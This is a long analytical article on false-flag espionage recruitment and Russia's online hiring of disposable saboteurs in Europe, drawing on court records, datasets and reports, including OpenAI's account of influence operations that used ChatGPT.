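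In September 2009 an undercover FBI employee telephoned Stewart Nozette, a scientist who had held high security clearances, and claimed to be from Mossad. Nozette had never worked for Mossad, but he had been a paid consultant to an aerospace company owned by the Israeli government for about ten years. He had also told a colleague that if the United States tried to jail him, he would go to Israel or another country and tell it everything he knew. He agreed to meet the caller that same day and went on to supply classified information for cash. He later pleaded guilty to attempted espionage. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing.

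The FBI already suspected both men and knew enough about them to choose a flag they would like, so their cases are a poor guide to how often a false flag would work on someone else. Failed stings also rarely become public. One exception is the sting on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whom the FBI suspected in the late 1990s of crimes that one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, had committed. A man posing as a Russian came to Kelley's door and offered to help him escape arrest. Kelley reported the visit, as required, but the FBI continued to suspect him.

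### Lying about the purpose as well

Since 2022, a number of Russians have set fire to army enlistment offices, and later to banks, post offices and police cars, after strangers recruited them by telephone under a false flag. The callers posed as staff of the FSB (Russia's domestic security service), the police or a bank, and falsely persuaded them that the attack would help catch criminals. Many of the recruits had already handed over their savings to the same callers.

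Russian officials blame Ukraine for these calls. They may often be right, but ordinary fraud gangs also pose as the FSB, and the person who lit the fire can rarely identify the caller. Defendants have reason to exaggerate how thoroughly they were fooled. Still, some were pensioners with no record of opposing the war, and it is hard to see why they would have attacked an enlistment office if they had understood what they were doing.

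A false purpose can also lead a person to kill someone unwittingly. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The women, Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong, said they believed they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show, and that the men who hired them had paid them to play similar pranks on strangers. Prosecutors argued that the women knew they were using poison. But in 2019 the prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah and let Huong plead guilty to a lesser offense, so no court settled whether the women had been deceived. North Korea denied involvement.

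### Consultants with a hidden client

An ordinary job is a good disguise for intelligence work that consists of writing reports. In December 2017 the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, announced that Chinese intelligence had used fake LinkedIn profiles to contact more than 10,000 Germans. That figure includes everyone who was contacted, and many of them may never have replied. The people behind the profiles posed as headhunters, consultants and think-tank researchers. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. In 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese intelligence was posing online as recruiters and consultancies.

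Jun Wei Yeo, a doctoral student from Singapore, pleaded guilty in 2020 to working illegally for Chinese intelligence in the United States. He had set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs, which drew more than 400 résumés, about 90% of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. Yeo paid some Americans to write reports for what he said were clients in Asia, then sent the reports to the Chinese government. He paid an Army officer at the Pentagon at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China.

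Yeo's disguise as a consultant limited what he could ask for. He could pay for an opinion about Afghanistan, but a request for classified documents would have been hard to explain. In November 2019 he flew to the United States intending to tell the officer whom he really worked for and ask for classified information, but the authorities stopped him when he landed and arrested him. Until then, the officer could have thought he was earning extra money as a consultant.

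### The Social Research Center in Latin America

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes accounts the company banned for using ChatGPT in covert propaganda campaigns. One campaign, run from Russia, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators also ran a research organization called the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

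The center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators controlled it through an invented person named Mia Clark. They used this name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center, many of them original research. The company called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*).

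OpenAI concluded that the researchers had worked in good faith. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the account that they did not know whom they served comes from reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT for their superiors. The operators took credit in these reports for events they had nothing to do with, so the reports are unreliable in places. But this claim is believable, because the work gave the researchers little reason to be suspicious. A study of Indian communities in Latin America has no obvious connection with the war in Ukraine.

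AI did surprisingly little of this work. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and also to translate and edit material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. These fakes were a minority of the workload, and the center's staff apparently wrote most of its original material themselves. People in Russia managed the staff using the Clark persona. There is no evidence that an AI chose whom to hire or decided what the center was for, but OpenAI can see only activity on its own service, so the operators may also have used other AI models.

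The operators also got one-off help from people who had never heard of the center. They claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from Lima's regional education authority in May 2026, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish article about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it had disrupted.

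OpenAI did not identify the organization responsible, but it noticed possible links to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Since the operators also claimed credit for things they hadn't done, this is weak evidence that they belonged to the network.

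Hiring real researchers takes longer than faking a think tank, but the result is harder to expose. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, describes accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it, and much of its research appeared to be copied. An email to one of these experts would have revealed the lie. The Social Research Center's researchers were real and believed in the work, so contacting one would not have exposed the center in the same way.

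This kind of hiring does not depend on AI. NPR mentions that OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and also commissioned articles from unsuspecting freelancers. An Iranian campaign in the same OpenAI report used AI in place of such writers. Its operators polished long articles with ChatGPT and used seven false names to deceive editors at about a dozen outlets into publishing almost 100 of them.

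### Why the deception can last

False-flag recruitments last when the supposed principal fits the target's loyalties. An Israeli company had already paid Nozette, and Pitts had spied for Moscow before. A target who likes the supposed principal has less reason to look for flaws in the story and may have been hoping to be approached.

Checking the story is also difficult. An interpreter who thinks she is spying for Denmark can't safely call the Danish embassy, because she would be telling a stranger that she is a spy and, if her recruiter is genuine, endangering him. Real intelligence officers use false names and insist on secrecy, so she would expect the very behavior that ought to make her suspicious. An unwitting employee could ask questions more safely, but has little reason to investigate an employer who pays her every month.

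Extra people can make the story more convincing. The Stasi supplied a priest and a senior British officer, and staged a wedding in a Copenhagen chapel for a former nun who refused to have sex before marriage. According to the NZ Herald, East German operatives played both the priest and the groom's mother. The performers had to speak the right language and keep to the story. Each additional performer also made exposure more likely, because they knew about the deception and could give it away.

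Plausible tasks help most in recruiting people who don't know whom they serve. The center's researchers did normal research, and the Peruvian schools received the kind of instruction that education authorities often send. But a principal can ask unwitting people only for things that fit the cover. The center's operators made the forgeries themselves, which was safer than asking an honest researcher.

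### How it breaks down

The deception becomes harder to sustain once the principal wants something that doesn't fit the story. A Danish officer could have obtained many NATO documents through his own government, so his interest in them was a little odd. The interpreter may have accepted it because allies do spy on each other. A research company would have had more trouble explaining such a request. Yet the CIA describes another interpreter, at the American embassy, whose lover claimed to work for a company devoted to world peace. She gave him thousands of secret documents and never asked what he did with them.

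Outsiders are often better placed to notice a problem. West German authorities ran background checks on anyone who wanted to marry a government employee with access to secrets, so the Stasi forbade its Romeos to marry the women they recruited. Western officers also learned to recognize the men by their short haircuts, because young West Germans wore their hair long at the time. An editor can now make some checks in a minute. One of the invented journalists in the Iranian campaign claimed to be an American freelancer, but The Straits Times reports that Instagram's transparency page showed the account was based in Iran.

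Operatives who discover the truth may turn against the people who deceived them. Aisyah and Huong had no reason to protect the men who had hired them, and they described the men to the police. But four of the North Korean suspects had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. A principal that expects its operatives to talk can leave before they do, but this doesn't help a service that wants to keep a source for years.

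Some people keep working for a service after learning whom they serve. A Romeo on the Black Sea coast in Bulgaria lied about who he was to a woman whom the Stasi called Inge. When a newspaper article exposed him, he had to admit the truth. She stayed with him, later got a job in the West German chancellor's office and passed information for several years. Inge was more attached to the man than to the country he had claimed to represent. Someone who had agreed out of loyalty to that country would have a stronger reason to feel betrayed, but might still be too frightened to say so. If Perry's story is true, a Jundallah fighter who discovered that he had been working for Israel could hardly have told his comrades.

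## How well does recruiting saboteurs and spies online work?

Maintaining a long deception takes effort, which an intelligence service makes because it wants the operative to continue working for it. It can care much less about what someone believes, or later tells the police, if it only needs them to burn down a warehouse one night. Western officials say that since 2022 Russia has filled many such jobs in Europe with disposable agents, untrained people it hires, usually online, for one or a few risky tasks and then abandons. The Kremlin denies any connection with the attacks.

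### Why Russia began hiring strangers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Officers like these had met possible recruits and slowly befriended them. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* summarizes a *Financial Times* report from February 2026, in which officials said the expulsions had forced the FSB and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, to change tactics. Both turned to criminals, migrants and unemployed people who would commit arson, assault or vandalism for small payments.

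The expulsions better explain whom Russia hired than how many attacks it ordered. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a January 2026 study by the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The center found two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The steepest rise came about two years after the main expulsions, so the course of the war probably contributed at least as much as they did. Disposable agents are also useful to a service that still has officers available, because they are cheap and can reveal little about who sent them if they are caught.

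Some of the recruiters came from Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. After Prigozhin died in August 2023, the Russian Defense Ministry absorbed Wagner's forces inside Russia. Officials told the *Financial Times* that Wagner recruiters who had signed up fighters in poor Russian regions were now looking for Europeans who needed money. One official said they "speak the same language" as the people they hire.

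UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* reports that a Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia recruited at least a dozen disposable agents in 2024 for sabotage in four EU countries. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject. European broadcasters investigated a network they linked to attacks in Czechia, Poland, Romania and Lithuania that year. According to Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), such recruits receive single tasks and often do not know whom they are working for.

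### From a Telegram post to a payment

In July 2024, reporters from several European outlets posed as a 26-year-old Estonian named Valeri Ivanov to find out how a Telegram account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot" in Russian) recruited people. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes the conversation, in which they wrote to the account as Ivanov and asked whether he could earn some money. Grey Zone, a Telegram channel associated with Wagner, had advertised Privet Bot to its 550,000 subscribers at least eight times in the previous year. One advertisement used clips of unrelated accidents to show fires that pro-Russian saboteurs had supposedly started in Romania.

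Ivanov entered his language and country in automated menus, and then a person seems to have taken over. The recruiter said he was sorry to hear that Ivanov was working alone. He requested proof of identity and asked whether Ivanov had served in the military, killed anyone, or committed a crime. He offered at least $10,000 per mission to burn a Ukrainian military vehicle, burn a truck with military equipment, or commit murder. Before any mission, he required Ivanov to practice with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself. The reporters then ended the conversation, which officials from four security agencies told them closely resembled real cases.

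The exchange compressed the recruitment cycle into a few messages. An advertisement replaced spotting, a handful of questions replaced assessment, and the test task replaced months of development. Much of this could have been automated.

But the recruiter learned almost nothing about Ivanov, whose identity document was fake. RUSI's study draws on a workshop where several participants described contacting recruiters undercover. The recruiters had asked for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and offered a list of tasks. Anyone who hires people this way will eventually hire a journalist or a police officer.

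Recruits who pass the test often get more serious work. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) found that tasks often became more serious as payments rose, starting with simple jobs for very small sums and sometimes ending in major arson or explosives attacks. Recruits usually film the result because the recruiter is too far away to see it, and the footage can also serve as propaganda.

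Payment tends to come afterwards, most often in cryptocurrency. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland and had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn it into cash. Many recruits get less than the recruiter promised. A Lithuanian court convicted an 18-year-old of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024, for which he had received a used car but not the promised €10,000. A recruiter has little reason to pay somebody he does not plan to use again, and the recruit can't easily complain to the police. But withholding payment saves little if it loses a recruit who might have taken a second job.

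### The Leyton warehouse fire

The best public record of the whole recruitment chain is *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), from Britain's Central Criminal Court. In it, the judge describes a fire in Leyton, east London, and the six young men she sentenced for it or for related crimes.

Dylan Earl lived with his parents in Leicester, worked for his father and sold cocaine. In June 2023 he joined a Russian-language Telegram channel called AP Wagner Chat, which had 47 other members. He was soon in touch with two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Britain banned Wagner as a terrorist organization that September. By March 2024 Earl, then 20, was telling people online that he worked for a private military company and would pay well for intelligence. One of them said he was serving in the British armed forces and could supply information. Privet Bot asked Earl whether he could get into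 bank accounts holding money for Ukraine, and told him to look for "those who are our kindred spirit".

The warehouse belonged to businesses that delivered goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment, and helped organize humanitarian aid. Instead of going there himself, Earl offered the "mission" to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London who worked at Gatwick Airport and needed money for ketamine. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who said Reeves offered him £20,000. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena, who was 19 and effectively homeless, found a driver he knew through his mother. Only Earl knew the purpose of the attack. Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person".

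Late on 20 March 2024, the men bought petrol on the way to the warehouse. Rose poured it around the outside and lit it while Mensah streamed it to Earl from his phone. Security cameras recorded both men, and Rose dropped a large knife. A truck driver parked beside the building tried to put the fire out. Residents of apartments above an office block five meters from the warehouse had to leave until it was safe. The fire brigade sent eight engines and 60 firefighters. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about £1.3 million.

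Mensah reported success twenty minutes after the fire started and soon began asking for his money. Earl's Wagner contacts complained that the job had been clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The Moscow Times cites a BBC report that they cut a £9,000 payment because Earl had not waited for final confirmation. Earl told a psychiatrist he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves had expected £8,000, but he said Earl told him he would get nothing because the work was not up to Wagner's standards. The judge found no evidence that Mensah ever received his £20,000. Privet Bot told Earl it would have to approve the time and place of the next fire.

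The next targets were a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, both owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled Russian businessman and critic of Vladimir Putin. There were 34 apartments above the two businesses. Earl paid for detailed reconnaissance videos of the buildings and discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin and sending him to prison in Russia. Reeves, who now knew Wagner was behind the work, tried to recruit Mensah again and sent him a video of an improvised bomb. Earl approached Ashton Evans, a cocaine customer in Wales, who quoted £25,000 and asked whether a fire would do instead of an explosion. Earl's messages also mention a warehouse in Czechia that someone would pay 35,000 to have burned.

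Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and had caught the others by August. In October 2025 the judge sentenced him to 17 years in custody, two of them for dealing cocaine, followed by six years of supervision. Reeves received 12 years in custody, Mensah nine, Asmena seven, and Rose eight years and ten months, including ten months for the knife. Evans received nine years for failing to report what he knew and for dealing cocaine. The jury acquitted the driver.

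Earl's lawyers presented him as a lonely young man whom Privet Bot had groomed. The judge noted his successful drug business and concluded that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". She thought his talk of supporting Russia may have been role play.

For about €5,000, Wagner got a fire that did roughly 300 times that amount in damage, without any Russian going near London. But within three weeks it lost Earl, a willing organizer, before he could attack targets that mattered more to the Kremlin. Earl lacked the patience to wait for an instruction, and a recruiter who knew him only online could do little about that except withhold the money.

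### What the datasets count

Several organizations have tried to count cases like this across Europe. *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, published in September 2025 by ICCT and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, lists incidents and the people who took part. Vlasenko (2025) gives its main numbers in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*. The Associated Press (AP) interviewed more than 40 European and NATO officials from 13 countries and included an incident only if Western officials linked it to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus. Insurance Journal (2025) published a version of AP's findings. ACLED, which maps political violence, also includes cases in which Russia is only a suspect.

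| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2022–2024 | Arson and serious sabotage | 48 |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | January 2022–July 2025 | Attacks and attempts by people with links to Russia | 110 |
| ICCT update | February 2022–February 2026 | The same | 151 |
| AP | February 2022–December 2025 | Incidents that Western officials link to Russia, including vandalism and cyberattacks | 145 |
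| ACLED | From 2022 | Suspected Russian activity causing damage or serious disruption | 190 |

These totals are less comparable than they look, because the AP's includes cyberattacks that no disposable agent carried out. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The AP's first count, which appeared in KSTP's *Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe* in March 2025, listed 59 incidents, and by May 2026 the total was more than 150. Much of an increase like this can come from adding older incidents. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in February 2026, only 12 had taken place since the summer of 2025. Twenty dated from 2024, eight from early 2025 and one from 2023, and many of these older incidents had become public only when investigators finished their work.

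The same delay makes it hard to tell whether the campaign is growing. The AP counted one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in 2025 by December. Some officials told the AP that Moscow had probably paused the campaign around the start of 2025 to please the new Trump administration, then resumed it at full pace. They may be right, but the delay also made the 2025 count the least complete.

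### Who takes the work, and for how much?

ICCT's update covers 172 people. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal ties to Russian intelligence, and 44 had a criminal record. Eleven were under 18, the youngest 16, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. In the first edition, which covered 131 people, the average age was 30 and the great majority were men. Many of the older recruits were in debt, unemployed or in manual jobs.

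Most came from former Soviet states, and Ukrainians were the most common nationality in the largest group. Participants in RUSI's workshop thought that Russia hires Ukrainians partly to turn Europeans against refugees. Russia may well welcome that effect, but there is also a simpler reason: many Ukrainian refugees are poor and speak Russian, and some know people in occupied territory. ICCT describes a common pattern in which a prewar acquaintance who now worked for the GRU contacted a refugee. Friends also recruited friends, as at Leyton. About 90% of the people in the dataset acted with at least one other person, so "online recruitment" often describes only how the first of them was recruited.

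About half of the attackers in ICCT's group did not live in the country they attacked. They came from countries such as Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria, and usually received only a few hundred euros. In January 2025 a Moldovan man on his first trip to Estonia broke the window of a Ukrainian restaurant and set the restaurant on fire. Video showed his arm burning as he ran away. He and an accomplice fled through Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, and police caught them in Italy.

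ICCT classes 26 people as believers, who were openly pro-Kremlin and, with one exception, knew they were working for Russian intelligence. It gives Earl's group as an example, but the trial record does not support this. The prosecution accepted that only Earl knew the purpose of the fire in advance, and the judge thought even he had acted mainly for money. If ICCT coded other cases from early press reports, it may have overestimated how many recruits were believers.

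RUSI provides the most detail on pay, though its evidence is looser. It held its workshop in Warsaw in November 2025 with police, academics, journalists and policy experts, and interviewed companies that trace cryptocurrency. The participants are anonymous and described cases they happened to know. They mentioned a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. One said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitments in Poland. That is a much higher share than among the American spies in Herbig's study, but a person who carries out one attack for a stranger has had little time to develop any other motive.

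### How often do the plots succeed?

In the first ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset, saboteurs carried out 89 of the 110 plots and the authorities foiled 21, a success rate of 81%. The *Financial Times*, however, reported that European services had thwarted more plots than Russia had carried out. The two reports may be compatible, because a public dataset will miss many failed plots. A fire is hard to hide, but security services often keep quiet about plots they stop early. Officials who say they stop most plots may also be counting some that would have collapsed anyway.

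A true success rate would have to count as failures everyone who answered an advertisement, sent in a passport photo and then did nothing. Indrek Kannik, who heads an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that this kind of recruitment is "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and minimal costs. A recruiter who can write to hundreds of people needs only a few of them to agree.

No dataset can show what share of recruits the police catch, because researchers usually learn a recruit's name only after an arrest. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified a culprit. Some of the attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia.

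### Iran, Israel and Ukraine

Iran has used similar methods in Israel, where it has had no embassy since 1979 and so no embassy officers whom Israel could expel. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported 13 serious cases of Iranian recruitment in 2024, in which prosecutors charged 27 Israelis. One was Vladislav Viktorson, a 30-year-old whom the Shin Bet said an Iranian contact had found on social media. According to the charges, he began with graffiti, then burned cars, and earned about $5,000 before agreeing to kill an Israeli and looking for weapons. The Shin Bet arrested him before the killing could take place.

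Iran seems to have done better with tasks that required only a camera. In October 2024 Israel announced the arrest of seven people from the Haifa area who had allegedly carried out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing air bases. Prosecutors said Iran had paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. They were not disposable recruits, and they worked through an intermediary. As in Europe, the public mostly knows about recruits who were caught.

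Russia accuses Ukraine of the same practice. Russian courts have convicted teenagers of burning railway equipment for money that strangers promised them on Telegram, and other Russians have set fires on the instructions of callers posing as the FSB. In December 2024 a bomb attached to a scooter killed Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's chemical and biological defense troops, outside his apartment building in Moscow. The FSB arrested a 29-year-old Uzbek man and said that Ukrainian intelligence had promised him $100,000 and a life in the EU. His confession is poor evidence because it was filmed in FSB custody. Ukrainian officials did tell journalists that their security service, the SBU, was behind the killing, which supports the Russian claim of Ukrainian involvement but not the details of the recruitment.

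If the FSB's version is broadly correct, the killing succeeded because the recruit had nothing very difficult to do. He received a finished bomb, and somebody else watched through a camera and set it off. Earl's recruits, by contrast, had to plan their own attack and buy their own petrol. An untrained person can be much more dangerous when the principal handles the skilled work.

Western claims about Russia deserve the same scrutiny as the FSB's claims about Ukraine. Many incidents in the AP's count rest on the word of officials, often anonymous ones, and Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, told the AP that Russia had no connection with the campaign. The evidence is strongest where an open court has examined the messages, as one did in London. In September 2024, OCCRP reported that nobody had yet linked Privet Bot to a specific act of sabotage, but the Leyton trial later did.

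### Can a failed plot still be a success?

How well the method works depends on Russia's aim. As a way to destroy things, it has had modest results. The AP found that most known acts of sabotage did minimal damage. A few did much more, such as the May 2024 fire that destroyed about 1,400 shops at the Marywilska 44 center in Warsaw. The Leyton fire forced businesses to relocate and frightened their staff, but nobody has shown that attacks like it noticeably reduced the supply of aid to Ukraine.

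Russia may care more about the public reaction to sabotage than about the physical damage. In October 2023 two Moldovans painted dozens of Stars of David on buildings in Paris, and admitted doing it at the "express demand" of a foreign handler. More than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread pictures of the graffiti. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested 11 people whom investigators connected to a series of similar provocations, including severed pigs' heads left outside mosques in and around Paris. Unskilled recruits can do this sort of work with simple tools such as a spray can.

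Sabotage also takes up investigators' time. The head of one large European intelligence service told the AP that investigating Russian interference now took as much of the agency's time as terrorism. In November 2025, explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland, and damage to the line stopped a train carrying almost 500 people. Nobody was hurt, but Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure. Saboteurs who cross several borders add to the work because the countries involved have to cooperate in the investigation.

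Officials and researchers often conclude that even failed plots serve Moscow. RUSI argues that such plots create fear, drain resources and let Russia see how quickly the authorities respond. This argument has some merit, especially on resources, where officials can at least describe the extra work. But if both a fire and an arrest count as victories for Russia, it is hard to imagine what would count as a defeat. The evidence for fear consists mainly of statements by security officials, who have reason to stress the threat. A better test, which RUSI does not offer, would compare public support for Ukraine before and after an attack.

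The attacks have also had drawbacks for Russia. Poland closed its last Russian consulate after the railway explosion. Prosecutors in the three Baltic states have formed joint teams, and British police train front-line officers to notice possible state involvement. One trainee detective flagged a warehouse arson in London after realizing that the business belonged to Ukrainians and held communications equipment used by the military. Long prison sentences may also deter some recruits, but not a teenager who thinks he is accepting an odd job rather than committing sabotage.

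Online recruits are harder to use for spying, because they seldom have access to secrets. They can photograph a base or place a camera beside a railway line, but they can't hand over documents from an office where they don't work. An insider such as Tolkachev, who could take documents home at lunchtime, is far more useful. *The Russian accused of spying on Palantir from Starbucks* (2026), an episode of the podcast Smashing Security, describes a man allegedly recruited on Telegram for $15,000 and sent across the world to spy on Palantir, an American data company. He told the police that he had wanted to ask a woman who worked there on a date.

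### The shift toward professional networks

In May 2026 Poland's internal security agency, ABW, published its first public report in more than a decade. According to the report, Russian sabotage in Poland in 2023 still relied mainly on "one-off agents" whom recruiters had found online. During 2024 and 2025 the Russian services put more effort into building larger cells from close-knit organized crime groups. They preferred former soldiers, militiamen and Wagner fighters, and trained more people inside Russia to use weapons and explosives.

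Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as it opened between 1991 and 2023, and arrested 62 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*. Notes from Poland adds that 48 of the investigations began in 2025. These numbers show how much busier the agency has become, but not what share of saboteurs were professionals, and ABW gives no figures for the shift to professionals. ICCT found that about 95% of perpetrators had no formal ties to Russian intelligence, but that doesn't establish the share of professionals either, because an experienced gangster would also fall into that group.

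Still, the railway attack fits ABW's description. Ukrainian authorities had already convicted the main suspect, Yevgeny Ivanov, in his absence for plotting arson with Russian military intelligence. Polish officials say he entered the country, carried out the attack and left. Earl, by contrast, had stayed at home until the police came. The man accused of coordinating a 2024 plot to put explosives in air cargo had a background in smuggling guns and explosives, and officials link him to at least four other plots. Incendiary parcels sent from Lithuania went off at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham that summer, and cargo operators had to change their security procedures.

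If ABW is right, the Russian services found that amateurs were not good enough for the attacks they most wanted. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that criminals working for cash were neither reliable nor particularly professional, and that his side could usually catch them. Experienced people can use explosives, follow a plan and escape. But they cost more, and Russia has to find, train and supply them, which takes much of the effort that online hiring had avoided. They are also likely to know more about the people who sent them.

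Russia still seems to be recruiting strangers online. In October 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) was still describing recruitment through Telegram. The following month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian services were looking for young and vulnerable people in the EU on Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord, and offering them $1,500 to $3,000 (UNN, *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord*, 2026). A service can use trained cells against railways and air cargo and still hire teenagers for graffiti and small fires, because it loses very little if they are caught.

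## How much does recruitment depend on meeting in person?

Dylan Earl organized the Leyton fire for recruiters he knew only through Telegram. Many intelligence officers would accept that a stranger online can arrange an arson attack, but doubt that one can run a serious spy. The Soufan Center, an American security research group, writes that some secrets "will only be shared face-to-face".

The belief that recruitment depends on meeting in person combines two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that a source will take grave risks only for someone he or she has met. The second is that an officer has to meet a source to judge whether that person is honest, has real access and can cope with the work. A source can trust an untrustworthy caller he or she knows only by telephone, and an officer can check a stolen document without meeting the person who took it.

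### The tradecraft paradox

Cunliffe's tradecraft paradox is mainly about the officer's trust in the source. Any contact with an official in Moscow or Beijing could alert the local security service, which could then arrest the official or secretly take over the correspondence to trap the officer. The greater this danger, the more the officer needs to know beforehand about the official's access, motives and honesty. But the ways of finding out, such as arranging a meeting, planting a microphone or hacking a phone, could also alert the security service.

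For most of the Cold War, installing a microphone took a long time and required someone to warn the team when the occupant left or came back. A security service that found the device could leave it in place and stage conversations for the listeners. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in Copenhagen, knew that Danish intelligence was probably listening to his embassy, so he telephoned his wife and complained about the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia as a deliberate signal to the West. He was sincere and later spied for Britain, but a KGB officer setting a trap could have made the same call. After a fruitless six-month bugging operation, Henry Crumpton of the CIA decided that in future he would first find out how much a target liked to talk.

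An officer can also skip the slow development stage and ask the target to spy right away, which is known as a five-minute pitch. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who paid Aldrich Ames, thought these pitches put great psychological pressure on the target and often failed. In Moscow, even making preliminary contact by telephone was hard. The KGB tapped foreigners' lines, and because payphones were numbered, it could quickly trace a call from one where it had seen an officer.

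The internet lets officers learn about people from a distance. Chinese intelligence stole American government personnel records in a breach discovered in the mid-2010s, and British intelligence looked for potential sources in the leaked customer files of Ashley Madison, a dating site for adulterers. But the officials Western services most want to recruit are often careful. Some members of Russia's elite have given up smartphones, and take the batteries out of their old phones before they discuss Kremlin politics. Stolen files can also be fake. In 2017 Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign planted fake emails to waste the time of hackers breaking into its accounts.

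Officers have also tried making friends online, in some cases as a way of getting to a meeting. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how JTRIG, a unit of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sometimes invented a person with a Facebook page and memberships in suitable forums, then befriended the target, in some cases with the help of intercepted messages. One possible aim was to prepare the way for MI6 to make contact. The CIA has used fake job websites to draw Iranian candidates across the border for meetings.

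Chinese state media reported that a foreign operative known as "Feige" recruited a low-level source, "Li", online and ran the case for several years through QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Li received ten years in prison, and Feige's old messages reportedly led investigators to about 40 more suspected spies. State media had an interest in frightening readers away from foreigners online. But if the story is broadly true, Li took a grave risk for an online contact, in one of the most closely monitored countries in the world. Handling Li online also left messages for investigators to read, which talking in a park would not have done.

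An officer working online may be talking to the wrong person. When a Russian operative pressured an American diplomat by email, the diplomat reported it. American security officials then replied in the diplomat's name and arranged their own meeting with the Russian.

Cunliffe concludes that the paradox will keep most senior officials in Moscow and Beijing out of reach. This is plausible, but he has to rely largely on memoirs, leaks and press reports, and a service that had recruited a Kremlin official online would keep it secret. The paradox is also much weaker in places where an officer can meet a candidate without being watched.

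In *‘The More Things Change’* (2017), Gioe, a former CIA officer, argues that technology has changed every part of the work, but that online contact cannot replace the close bond between an officer and a source. According to Cunliffe, Gioe expects in-person meetings to almost always play some part because they are the best way to assess a source. Cunliffe adds that online methods might reduce these meetings to one per case. But even one would be too many for some sources, including one of the most damaging spies in American history.

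### Robert Hanssen's letters to Moscow

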